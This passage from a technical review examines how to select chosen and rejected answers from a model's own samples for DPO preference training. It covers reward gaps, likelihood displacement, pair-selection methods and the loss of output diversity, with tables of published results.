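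The recipe still works because any answer scoring between the mean and $\mu-2\sigma$ makes a decent rejected answer. As $n$ rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, apart from a slight drop for the instruction-tuned Llama between 100 and 200. With a second reward model, Skywork, results also improved before levelling off, and scores on four standard academic tests did not fall. However, the 49.1% that the paper compares with earlier work seems to come from the exact rule, since it is identical to the result for pairing the best of 400 samples with one at $\mu-2\sigma$.

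The expected best reward is 1.16σ above the mean with five samples, 1.87σ with 20, 2.32σ with 60 and 2.75σ with 200. Going from five samples to 20 therefore adds about 0.7σ, while going from 60 to 200 adds only about 0.4σ. Five samples are a reasonable minimum and a few dozen a reasonable maximum for most compute budgets, provided the rejected answer doesn't get worse as more are sampled. Pace and colleagues found that best-worst pairs kept improving up to 64 samples, but they were training reward models, which have to recognise terrible answers, whereas a policy only has to stop writing them.

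### What the DPO gradient does with a pair

The DPO loss does not contain the reward gap, so the gap can matter only through the answers it brings into the dataset. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],$$

$$z=\beta\,\big\{h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big\}.$$

The bracket directs the update towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-z)$ sets its strength. The implicit reward margin, $z$, measures how far training has already moved the policy towards the chosen answer. Before training, $z$ is zero for every pair, so (D, E) and (A, C) both get a weight of one half. Once $z$ reaches 2.2, the weight is 0.1 and the pair has little influence left.

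The loss beta determines how long that takes. Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.01 for three of their four models. A margin of 2.2 then requires the two log ratios to differ by 220. For two answers of 400 tokens, that means raising the log probability of one by about a quarter of a nat per token and lowering that of the other by the same amount. Training reaches this margin quickly if the answers are easy to tell apart. In their loss curves, best-worst pairs reached the lowest loss of the six datasets they compared, while the loss for the best answer against $\mu+2\sigma$ stagnated. They interpret the first case as overfitting and the second as underfitting.

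Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They put the reward model's scores inside the sigmoid and conclude that a wide gap saturates it, leaving no signal to learn from. But $z$ consists of the policy's log ratios, which start at zero however wide the reward gap is. The 5.0σ comparison in their results is also evidence against this explanation.

Pairs with equal reward gaps can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. In the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, a pass-or-fail scorer would give every pair the same gap, yet replacing the 14B model's own failures with those of a 1B Llama model raised the 14B model's score from 59.7% to 63.3%. To explain this, they approximate the model as linear near its starting point. Each pair then moves the parameters along the difference between the two answers' features. Shared features cancel, so a near miss provides little training signal.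 They also prove a lower bound on the benefit of switching to another source of rejected answers. The benefit grows with the distance the new answers move the model in a useful direction and shrinks with the share of that movement that goes the wrong way. The bound's error term grows with the square of the total step size, so the guarantee is only informative for short training.

### When both answers become less likely

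DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers, but they found cases where it goes to answers that are the opposite of what the builder wanted.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt that asks whether it agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most. For every token pair and all three models they tested, the chosen token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

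The explanation lies in how a model scores the next token. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each token has a vector of its own. A token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Take an invented case with two numbers per token, the first roughly measuring agreement:

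| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +0.75 |
| No | (−1, 0.5) | −0.25 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | −0.75 |

"No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 0.5), and the last column is the inner product of that difference with each token's vector. "No" pulls ahead of "Never", as the loss demands. But "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so moving away from it means moving towards agreement, and "Yes" gains most of all. (The example keeps the token vectors fixed. In real training they change too.)

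For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the risk. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors at every token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The CHES score is zero when the sums are identical, negative when they point in different directions, and positive when the rejected answer's sum points the same way but is longer. The score is therefore sensitive to answer length, and in high-scoring pairs the rejected answer is often the longer one. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the chosen answers' probabilities fell further in groups with higher scores. Similarity measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict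 this drop.

The most important result for self-generated data concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and always preferred a refusal to a compliant answer. When both answers were refusals or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Although the labeling favored refusals, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma.

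Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop, and keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a supervised term for the chosen answers helped too, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so a builder could get much of the benefit by requiring each pair to contain two different kinds of answer.

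A minimum reward gap would not exclude every risky pair. A and C have close rewards and nearly the same text, while D and A differ by only 0.6 in reward but have different content. Close rewards and similar text often go together, which may partly explain why neighbouring candidates made such poor pairs in translation. A builder who wants to rule out likelihood displacement should compare the texts as well as the scores.

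### Is a better chosen answer worth more than a wider gap?

Pairing the best answer with the worst both improves the chosen answer and widens the quality gap between the two. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates these effects in two series of experiments, which start from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and use five answers of graded quality to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. One series always chooses the best answer and varies the rejected one, while the other always rejects the worst and varies the chosen one. Without preference training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 is 12.7%.

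| Quality of the varied answer | Best answer chosen, rejected varies | Worst answer rejected, chosen varies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Changing the rejected answer moves the win rate by 3 points, while changing the chosen answer moves it by 11. In a second experiment with more closely matched datasets, improving the chosen answers while keeping the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4. However, even the narrow gaps averaged 1.3 points on the reward model's scale, so the experiment doesn't cover the nearly equal pairs that Xiao and colleagues found performed worst.

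The paper supports this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers, and suppose the two answers in a pair are independent draws. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This holds whether or not preferences follow Bradley-Terry. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio is one everywhere and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. If the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the reference model and $\beta=1$, the result is exactly $\pi_w$. Training on best-of-five answers against random ones would then produce the best-of-five policy.

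The formula also shows that the choice of rejected answer matters in theory. Suppose $\beta=1$ and one answer is at the 83rd percentile of reward while another is at the median. Relative to their probabilities under the reference model, training on best-of-five against random samples has a target that favours the better answer by a factor of 7.7. Using the worst of five as the rejected answer raises that factor to 625, a far more extreme target, though training on finite data stops well short of it.

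Lambert's account of delta learning instead emphasised the contrast between the two answers in a pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence, most clearly in a toy experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1. A preference pair trains the model towards more or less of a feature without setting a target amount.

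The same effect improves models on real tasks. Geng and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from Qwen-2.5-3B to answers from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, without a judge. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the model's official preference data, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. In a test closer to a self-generated dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own most likely answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and its score rose by 0.4 points. Fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered its score by 1.2 points.

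They then built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved until the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This fits the Direct Nash Optimization runs, in which raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 changed little. Raising the quality of the chosen answers also made little difference once it matched that of the 8B model being trained. Two datasets made the model worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72B model, and their rejected answers came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. Both answers in each pair were far better than anything the 8B model could write, and both became less likely during training.

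The two papers start from the same model but seem to disagree about how much the chosen answer's quality matters. Their results may be compatible if the lower-quality chosen answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were below the model's own level, where Geng and colleagues also find that quality matters. In a self-generated dataset, the best of several samples is a little above the model's average if the scorer is decent. A builder then mainly needs enough contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, and widening the gap further helps little.

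The contrast between two answers also depends on which reward model scores them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20% to 30% of the pairs in popular preference datasets, a reward model scores the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one. Best-worst pairing prevents this under the builder's own scorer, but not under others. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs with the widest gap under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another of similar accuracy.

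### Selecting pairs by what the model has left to learn

If $\sigma(-z)$ controls how much the policy can still learn from a pair, a builder could use it to select pairs. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that the reward model's margin and the policy's implicit margin often lead to opposite judgments of the same pair. They select pairs by the distance between the two margins, so a pair ranks highly if the reward model scores its responses far apart and the policy has not yet learned that gap. The method beat selection by either margin alone, including on data that models generated themselves.

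Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a similar rule from the gradient. Let $q$ be the true usefulness of an answer and $g$ the gradient of its log probability. From two samples, the direction that most improves average usefulness is roughly $q_w g_w+q_l g_l$. A DPO step moves along $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g_w-g_l)$. The inner product of the two estimates how much the step helps. If both gradients have squared length $C$ and their cosine similarity is $\rho$, it works out as

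$$\beta\,C\,\sigma(-z)\,(1-\rho)\,(q_w-q_l).$$

Jin and colleagues set $\rho$ to zero in their selection rule because they expect gradients of different answers to be nearly unrelated in a large model. They then pick the pair with the highest $\sigma(-z)(q_w-q_l)$. Suppose an earlier version of the model already favours D over E with $z=3$ but is undecided between D and A. The pair (D, E) scores $0.047\times2.2=0.10$ and (D, A) scores $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, so the rule picks (D, A) despite its narrower gap. Without the factor $1-\rho$, however, the rule no longer lowers the score of a pair of paraphrases.

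They tested the rule on personalised writing with LLaMA2-7B, drawing ten candidates per prompt and scoring each by word overlap (ROUGE-1) with what the user had really written:

| Pair selection | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| By likelihood ratio (DICE) | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Widest gap in overlap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
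| Gap times $\sigma(-z)$ | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Plain best-worst pairing (the third row) accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The gradient term adds 0.013 on headlines and almost nothing elsewhere. The comparison also puts DICE, an earlier method that pairs answers by the model's own likelihood ratios, at a disadvantage. Word overlap with the user's text was used both to select the pairs and to grade the results, and DICE had no access to it. Drawing new candidates after every pass over the data brought no clear benefit.

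### Random pairs as a baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether actively selecting pairs works better than drawing them at random. It used online DPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs, and the model updates before the next batch. The active method first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then chose the pairs with the widest implicit margin from those prompts. Both methods had the same labelling budget.

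The study used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Its judges ranged from a small classifier to the GPT-5 family. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. With Qwen3-1.7B and the Skywork reward model as judge, both methods won 50% to 60% of comparisons against the SFT model, with no significant difference between them. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

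Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver, a safety reward model, as the judge, random selection cut its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points. Only some runs collapsed, so the standard deviation across runs was 15.9 points. With active selection, the average changed by only 0.06 points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on the same task, active selection preserved general ability better in all three models tested, but random selection won more comparisons.

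This result is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' because the two studies select at different stages. Oh and colleagues use the policy's own margins to choose which pairs to label, before any judge has seen them. *Less is More* found those margins only weakly correlated with a reward model's, so they are a poor guide to quality. Xiao and colleagues score every candidate first and then use the rewards to choose. Using existing scores requires no extra scoring, and Pace and colleagues had found randomly paired answers clearly worse than best-worst pairs for training a reward model. Oh and colleagues also tried only one active method. Their result is mainly a reason to avoid elaborate selection based on the model's uncertainty.

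### Limiting how often an answer appears

When several pairs are drawn from each prompt, a rule that maximises the gap repeatedly selects the same extreme answers. The four widest gaps among the five candidates are (D, E), (A, E), (B, E) and (C, E), so E would be the rejected answer in all four pairs, and the model would not learn whether D is better than A.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* prevents this with a cap. Its scoring checklist for each prompt marks some items as essential, and the pairs must follow five rules:

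1. The chosen answer gets full credit on the essential items, with at most one partial credit.
2. The rejected answer fails at least one essential item or gets partial credit on at least two.
3. The total scores differ by at least a set minimum, which was 5 points in the tests below.
4. Of the pairs that remain, up to four with the widest gaps enter the dataset.
5. No answer appears in more than two pairs.

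If we ignore the checklist and apply the last three rules to the five candidates, with a minimum gap of 0.5 and the widest gaps first, we select (D, E) and (A, E), after which E can't be used again. The pair with the next widest gap is (D, C), after which D can't be used again either. The remaining pairs are all among the paraphrases, and their gaps are below the minimum.

Removing or changing one rule at a time gave these average scores on the developers' own benchmark, where the model scored 59.5 before training:

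| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| All rules | 61.0 |
| Random pairs above the minimum gap | 60.8 |
| Narrowest gaps above the minimum | 60.0 |
| No cap on reuse | 59.3 |
| No requirements on essential items | 58.4 |

Once a pair clears the minimum, taking the widest gap instead of a random one adds only 0.25 points, which could easily be noise. The cap adds 1.7 points. If either the cap or the requirements on essential items are removed, training doesn't improve on the starting model. Repeating an answer isn't always harmful. When Liu and colleagues skipped rejection sampling and trained on all 64 SFT samples, a tournament that put strong answers into several pairs did better than pairing each sample once. The repeated answers there were mostly winners facing different opponents, whereas a rule that maximises the gap can repeat a single bad answer as often as a good one.

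## How much diversity does selection cost, and can it be kept?

A cap on reuse stops one bad answer from filling a dataset, but the dataset can still be narrow in other ways. Researchers use "diversity" to mean three things: the range of requests the prompts cover, how much the answers labelled for one prompt differ, and how much the trained model's answers differ in substance, not just wording, when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

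*Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) lists varied prompts and varied answers among the features of a good preference dataset. It doesn't list variety in the trained model's output, and varied prompts and answers don't guarantee it. D and E are the least similar answers in the running example, but training on the pair (D, E) still moves probability towards a single answer.

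### What each rule does to variety

A selection rule changes the mix of prompts mainly by discarding some of them. Best-worst pairing, RSO and MBR can take a pair from almost every prompt, but a minimum reward gap like RS-DPO's can leave most prompts without a pair. Human labelling can also reduce the number of prompts, because a fixed number of labels covers fewer prompts when each prompt needs more labels.

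Best-worst pairing guarantees that the two answers chosen for a prompt differ in score, but not that they differ in content. MBR tends to choose from the largest group of similar answers. Pairing the top and bottom of the MBR ranking gives (A, E) and leaves out D, the only good alternative to the paraphrases.

In RSO, the sampling beta controls how often each candidate appears in the pairs. Candidate E almost never appears when beta is 0.5, but it appears in about 31% of pairs when beta is 5. The sampling temperature affects the candidate pool, before any selection. A higher temperature makes the candidates more varied, but they may differ only in wording, or the added variety may come from answers too poor to use.

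The loss beta strongly affects how diverse the trained model's answers are. One measure of diversity is the effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy, which is 5 when five answers are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same one. For the five candidates, the optimal policy has an effective number of 4.3 at $\beta=1$, 3.3 at 0.5 and 1.03 at 0.1. DPO with a small loss beta pushes the model towards a single answer.

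The same arithmetic applies when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer $y_1$, the rest prefer $y_2$, and the SFT model gives both equally often. Bradley-Terry turns the split into a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the optimal policy gives the answers in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If people split 60–40 between two answers, $\beta=1$ reproduces the split exactly, while $\beta=0.1$ gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard objective over-represents majorities in this way, and notes that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Machine labels can make this worse, because a reward model that scores the majority's answer slightly higher will label it as better every time, and the dataset will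 not record the preference of the other 40%.

### How much variety post-training removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the model at every step. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's variety:

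| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Preference training is thus only one cause of lost variety, and how much it removes depends on the earlier training. Fine-tuning on data from two teacher models had already removed most of the Think model's variety, so DPO could remove little more. The Instruct model learned from more sources and had more variety left to lose when DPO began. The preference pairs for both models came largely from other models, so the experiment shows how DPO can affect variety but doesn't test pairs built from a model's own samples.

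Part of the loss in diversity is desirable, because some of the variety came from mistakes the model no longer makes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. They also cite earlier work in which preference-tuned models kept more variety than others among their high-quality answers.

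In creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This measure counts similar stories as partly the same. A judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

On GSM8K's word problems, 16 samples from the trained models amounted to only about 1.3 different answers. Majority voting over the samples raised the Think model's accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the pretrained model. If a preference dataset were built by pairing the best and worst samples from the trained models, there would be almost no contrast within the pairs.

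Loss of diversity isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

### Choosing different answers to label

Jinnai and Honda start from a practical problem. Best-worst pairing needs a score for every candidate, which costs little with a reward model but a lot with human labellers. Their method, annotation-efficient preference optimization (AEPO), picks a few candidates first and asks for labels only on those. It picks the set $Y$ of $k$ answers that maximises an objective called diverse MBR:

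$$\sum_{y\in Y}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'\neq y}u(y,y')\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{y\in Y}\;\sum_{y'\in Y,\;y'\neq y}u(y,y').$$

The first term adds up the answers' MBR scores, which measure how well each agrees with the whole pool. The second subtracts the similarity between the selected answers themselves, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When $k=2$, the second term is simply $\lambda$ times the similarity of the two answers. Using the similarities from the running example, with the sums divided by all five candidates:

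| Pair | Sum of MBR scores | Similarity | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.90 | **0.97** | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| A and D | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.77 | **0.57** | 0.37 |
| A and E | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.56 | **0.41** |
| D and E | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With $\lambda=0$ the labeller compares two paraphrases. With $\lambda=0.5$ the labeller sees A and D, and presumably prefers D. With $\lambda=1$ the pair is A and E, so D, the candidate with the highest reward, never gets a label. The objective contains no reward, so it does not distinguish an unusual good answer from an unusual bad one.

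Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They drew up to 128 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and trained with DPO. A reward model stood in for the human labellers, and two others, Eurus and PairRM, compared the results with the SFT model. All rows except the last use the same number of labels:

| Selection | Share of prompts used | Win rate, Eurus | Win rate, PairRM |
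|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | all | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 1/2 | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| Best and worst of 128 | 1/64 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| AEPO, $\lambda=0$ (MBR alone) | all | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| AEPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | all | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| AEPO, $\lambda=1$ | all | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| AEPO, $\lambda=2$ | all | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Best and worst of 128, 64 times the labels | all | 67.3% | 64.2% |

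Picking the two most typical answers did worse than picking two at random, as expected if typical answers are often near-copies of each other. Adding the diversity term gained about five points on Eurus and two on PairRM. Best-worst pairing from 128 candidates barely improved on the SFT model when its labels covered only one prompt in 64, which shows how much prompt variety matters.

When every candidate was labelled, best-worst pairing won by a wide margin. AEPO is therefore useful when people do the labelling. A builder who trusts a reward model can label all 128 candidates and has little reason to leave any out.

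AEPO's advantage over random pairs was larger on Anthropic's harmlessness dataset than on its helpfulness dataset. On helpfulness, AEPO's win rate against the SFT model was 62.1%, compared with 61.5% for random pairs and 63.0% for best-worst pairs from eight answers on a quarter of the prompts. On harmlessness, the win rates were 71.6% for AEPO, 68.3% for random pairs and 64.2% for best-worst pairs from eight answers. AEPO's harmlessness result was close to the 72.4% that best-worst pairing reached with 64 times as many labels.

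Jinnai and Honda suggest that a model can learn helpfulness from a few excellent answers but needs a wide range of examples to learn to avoid harm. Another possible reason is that answers to a harmful request tend to be either refusals or compliance, so a rule that selects dissimilar answers will often pick one of each. The results of Razin and colleagues' safety experiments also favoured such pairs.

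The diversity term needs care when a builder labels more than two answers per prompt, because average distance can be high even if the set contains duplicates. For example, if four answers form two pairs of duplicates, with a distance of 1 between the pairs, their average distance is 0.67, which is higher than that of four different answers that are all 0.6 apart. In a test where a model recommended cities, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) found that rewarding average distance produced recommendations dominated by two cities. A score based on the determinant of the similarity matrix, which is zero if any two answers are identical, produced a wider range of cities.

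A selection rule can only pick from answers the model produced. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models to everyday prompts. For example, some people who write to a chatbot about a bereavement want it to affirm their faith, while others want a secular reply. People's preferences varied widely, but nearly all the models' English answers leaned the same way. A set of four samples contained an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, and raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

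A simple prompt worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Training on one model's answers to this prompt taught such preferences far better than training on samples from all 21 models. But RSO's acceptance rule and MBR's pseudo-references both assume independent draws from the policy. These answers are not independent, because the model writes them together, and it might rarely write them without the prompt.

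### Pairing rare good answers with common bad ones

AEPO varies the answers that go into the dataset. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, aim at the variety of the trained model's output. Their method, DivPO, changes only the choice of pairs and then trains with the ordinary DPO loss:

1. Sample and score the candidates.
2. Put every answer close to the highest reward into a chosen set and every answer close to the lowest into a rejected set. "Close" means within a share $\rho$ of the distance between the highest and lowest rewards.
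3. Pair the rarest answer in the chosen set with the commonest answer in the rejected set.

An answer can count as rare because it has a low probability under the model, because it uses infrequent words, or because a judge model rates it as rare when comparing the answers. With $\rho=0$ the method reduces to pairing the best candidate with the worst, and with $\rho=50\%$ every candidate is in one of the two sets.

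If A's reward in the running example were 1.7, just above D's 1.6, best-worst pairing would choose (A, E) and reinforce the answer the model already gives most of the time. The rewards would span 2.3 points, so with $\rho=40\%$ the margin would be 0.92. A, B, C and D would all score at least $1.7-0.92=0.78$ and enter the chosen set, while E would be alone in the rejected set. DivPO would pick (D, E) because D is the least like the others. D's reward is 0.1 lower than A's, but training on this pair would teach the model an answer it would otherwise give less often.

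Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Among the validly formatted records from 10,000 attempts, the number of distinct values averaged 24% of the number of entries. DPO on pairs of valid and invalid records lowered this to 20% with a fixed dataset and 9% when the model kept generating new samples during training. DivPO raised it to 45% with a fixed dataset and 54% with new samples. Nearly all the DivPO records were valid, compared with 46% before training, and a reward model scored them about as highly as the original records.

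The task favors the method, though. Every valid record had the same reward, so preferring rare records did not lower the reward, and training and testing used the same single prompt.

The second task does have a trade-off. The model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and Lanchantin and colleagues counted the different words in 16 such lists. The ArmoRM reward model both selected the pairs and judged the win rates against the original model. Here rarity means low probability:

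| Training | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the best answer | 22.8 | 82.9% |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, $\rho=1\%$ | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=10\%$ | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, $\rho=20\%$ | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=30\%$ | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho=50\%$ | 72.1 | 39.7% |

Fine-tuning on the winners alone lost more than half of the variety, even more than DPO did. DivPO's headline result, 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, comes from $\rho=30\%$. The win rate at that setting is 16 points below DPO's, although Lanchantin and colleagues describe the two as similar. At $\rho=10\%$ the win rates match, but the gain in variety shrinks to about 10%. Even that gain is uncertain, because at $\rho=1\%$ DivPO should behave almost exactly like best-worst DPO, yet the two differ by five words.

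The effect was weaker in full stories. When the original model wrote a paragraph from each list, the paragraphs based on lists from DivPO at 30% had 15% more unique words than those based on lists from DPO, with slightly lower rewards. Still, DivPO lets a builder adjust diversity, which best-worst pairing does not. Raising the temperature can also increase diversity without training, but it sharply reduced the quality of the original model's output in the task of inventing people.

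### Later tests and larger models

Other researchers have had mixed results with DivPO. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) applied it to short stories and found that the chosen answers were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. Common measures of diversity favour short texts, so a rule that maximises them tends to select shorter answers. DivPO did not make the stories significantly more varied than the original model's. But the study kept only the 3,000 pairs with the largest gain in diversity score, which may have made the length problem worse than in the original DivPO.

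One alternative to DivPO asks the model to redraft each story to make it less repetitive. It keeps a pair only if the redraft is better and more varied than the first version and within five words of its length. This produced a small but statistically significant gain in the variety of stories. Four people compared the stories with DivPO's and picked the new method's as more diverse 52% to 73% of the time, though two of the four were involved in the study.

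DivPO did better on general prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts and counted how many of its answers to a prompt differed in meaning. They compared DivPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with their own method, DARLING. DARLING multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

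| Training | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DivPO lost much less variety than GRPO but also gained less quality. DARLING improved both, including in the 70-billion-parameter model, so variety and quality don't have to conflict. But DARLING samples and scores new answers throughout training, so its success doesn't show that choosing better pairs for a fixed dataset would achieve the same result.

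Whether DivPO lowers quality also seems to depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning. DivPO increased variety in both modes. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.2% without reasoning but fell from 75.8% to 71.7% with it.

The paper's method, MoDA, was more varied on average and reached 73.2% and 76.8%. It trains the model to answer under six numbered roles and rewards each answer for differing from the others, provided it clears a quality threshold. Users who want one ordinary answer leave the role out. Variety was measured with the roles and the benchmark scores without them, so the scores don't measure how good the varied answers are. On NoveltyBench, which scored the varied answers, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without reasoning but fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with it.

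There is little evidence on pair selection in larger models. The largest model in these tests of DivPO was a 13-billion-parameter Olmo, which Deshpande and colleagues trained on pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model. DivPO left the variety of the larger model's stories unchanged, and their own method increased it slightly.

### Repeated rounds

Many recipes alternate between training a model and sampling from it. A small loss of variety can build up over the rounds, because each round's candidates come from a narrower model. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) tracked this over six rounds with Mistral-7B on mathematics problems. Each round paired at most five correct solutions per problem with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 10 to 12 points, but solution variety fell steadily, and fell faster with 50 samples per problem than with 10.

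DIVE pools the samples from all rounds so far, removes outliers, and then adds solutions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the set's variety. The outlier filter was necessary because selecting for variety alone lowered accuracy. With 50 samples, the average distance between correct GSM8K solutions was 0.152 with DIVE and 0.106 without it, at nearly the same accuracy (72.2% and 71.8%). On the harder MATH problems, the distances were 0.273 and 0.228. These results come from each method's best round, but the variety also persisted across rounds.

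The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems. With DIVE, the model solved 97.2% of GSM8K problems and 58.6% of MATH problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 97.5% and 60.6% without DIVE. The solutions may have differed more in wording than in method.

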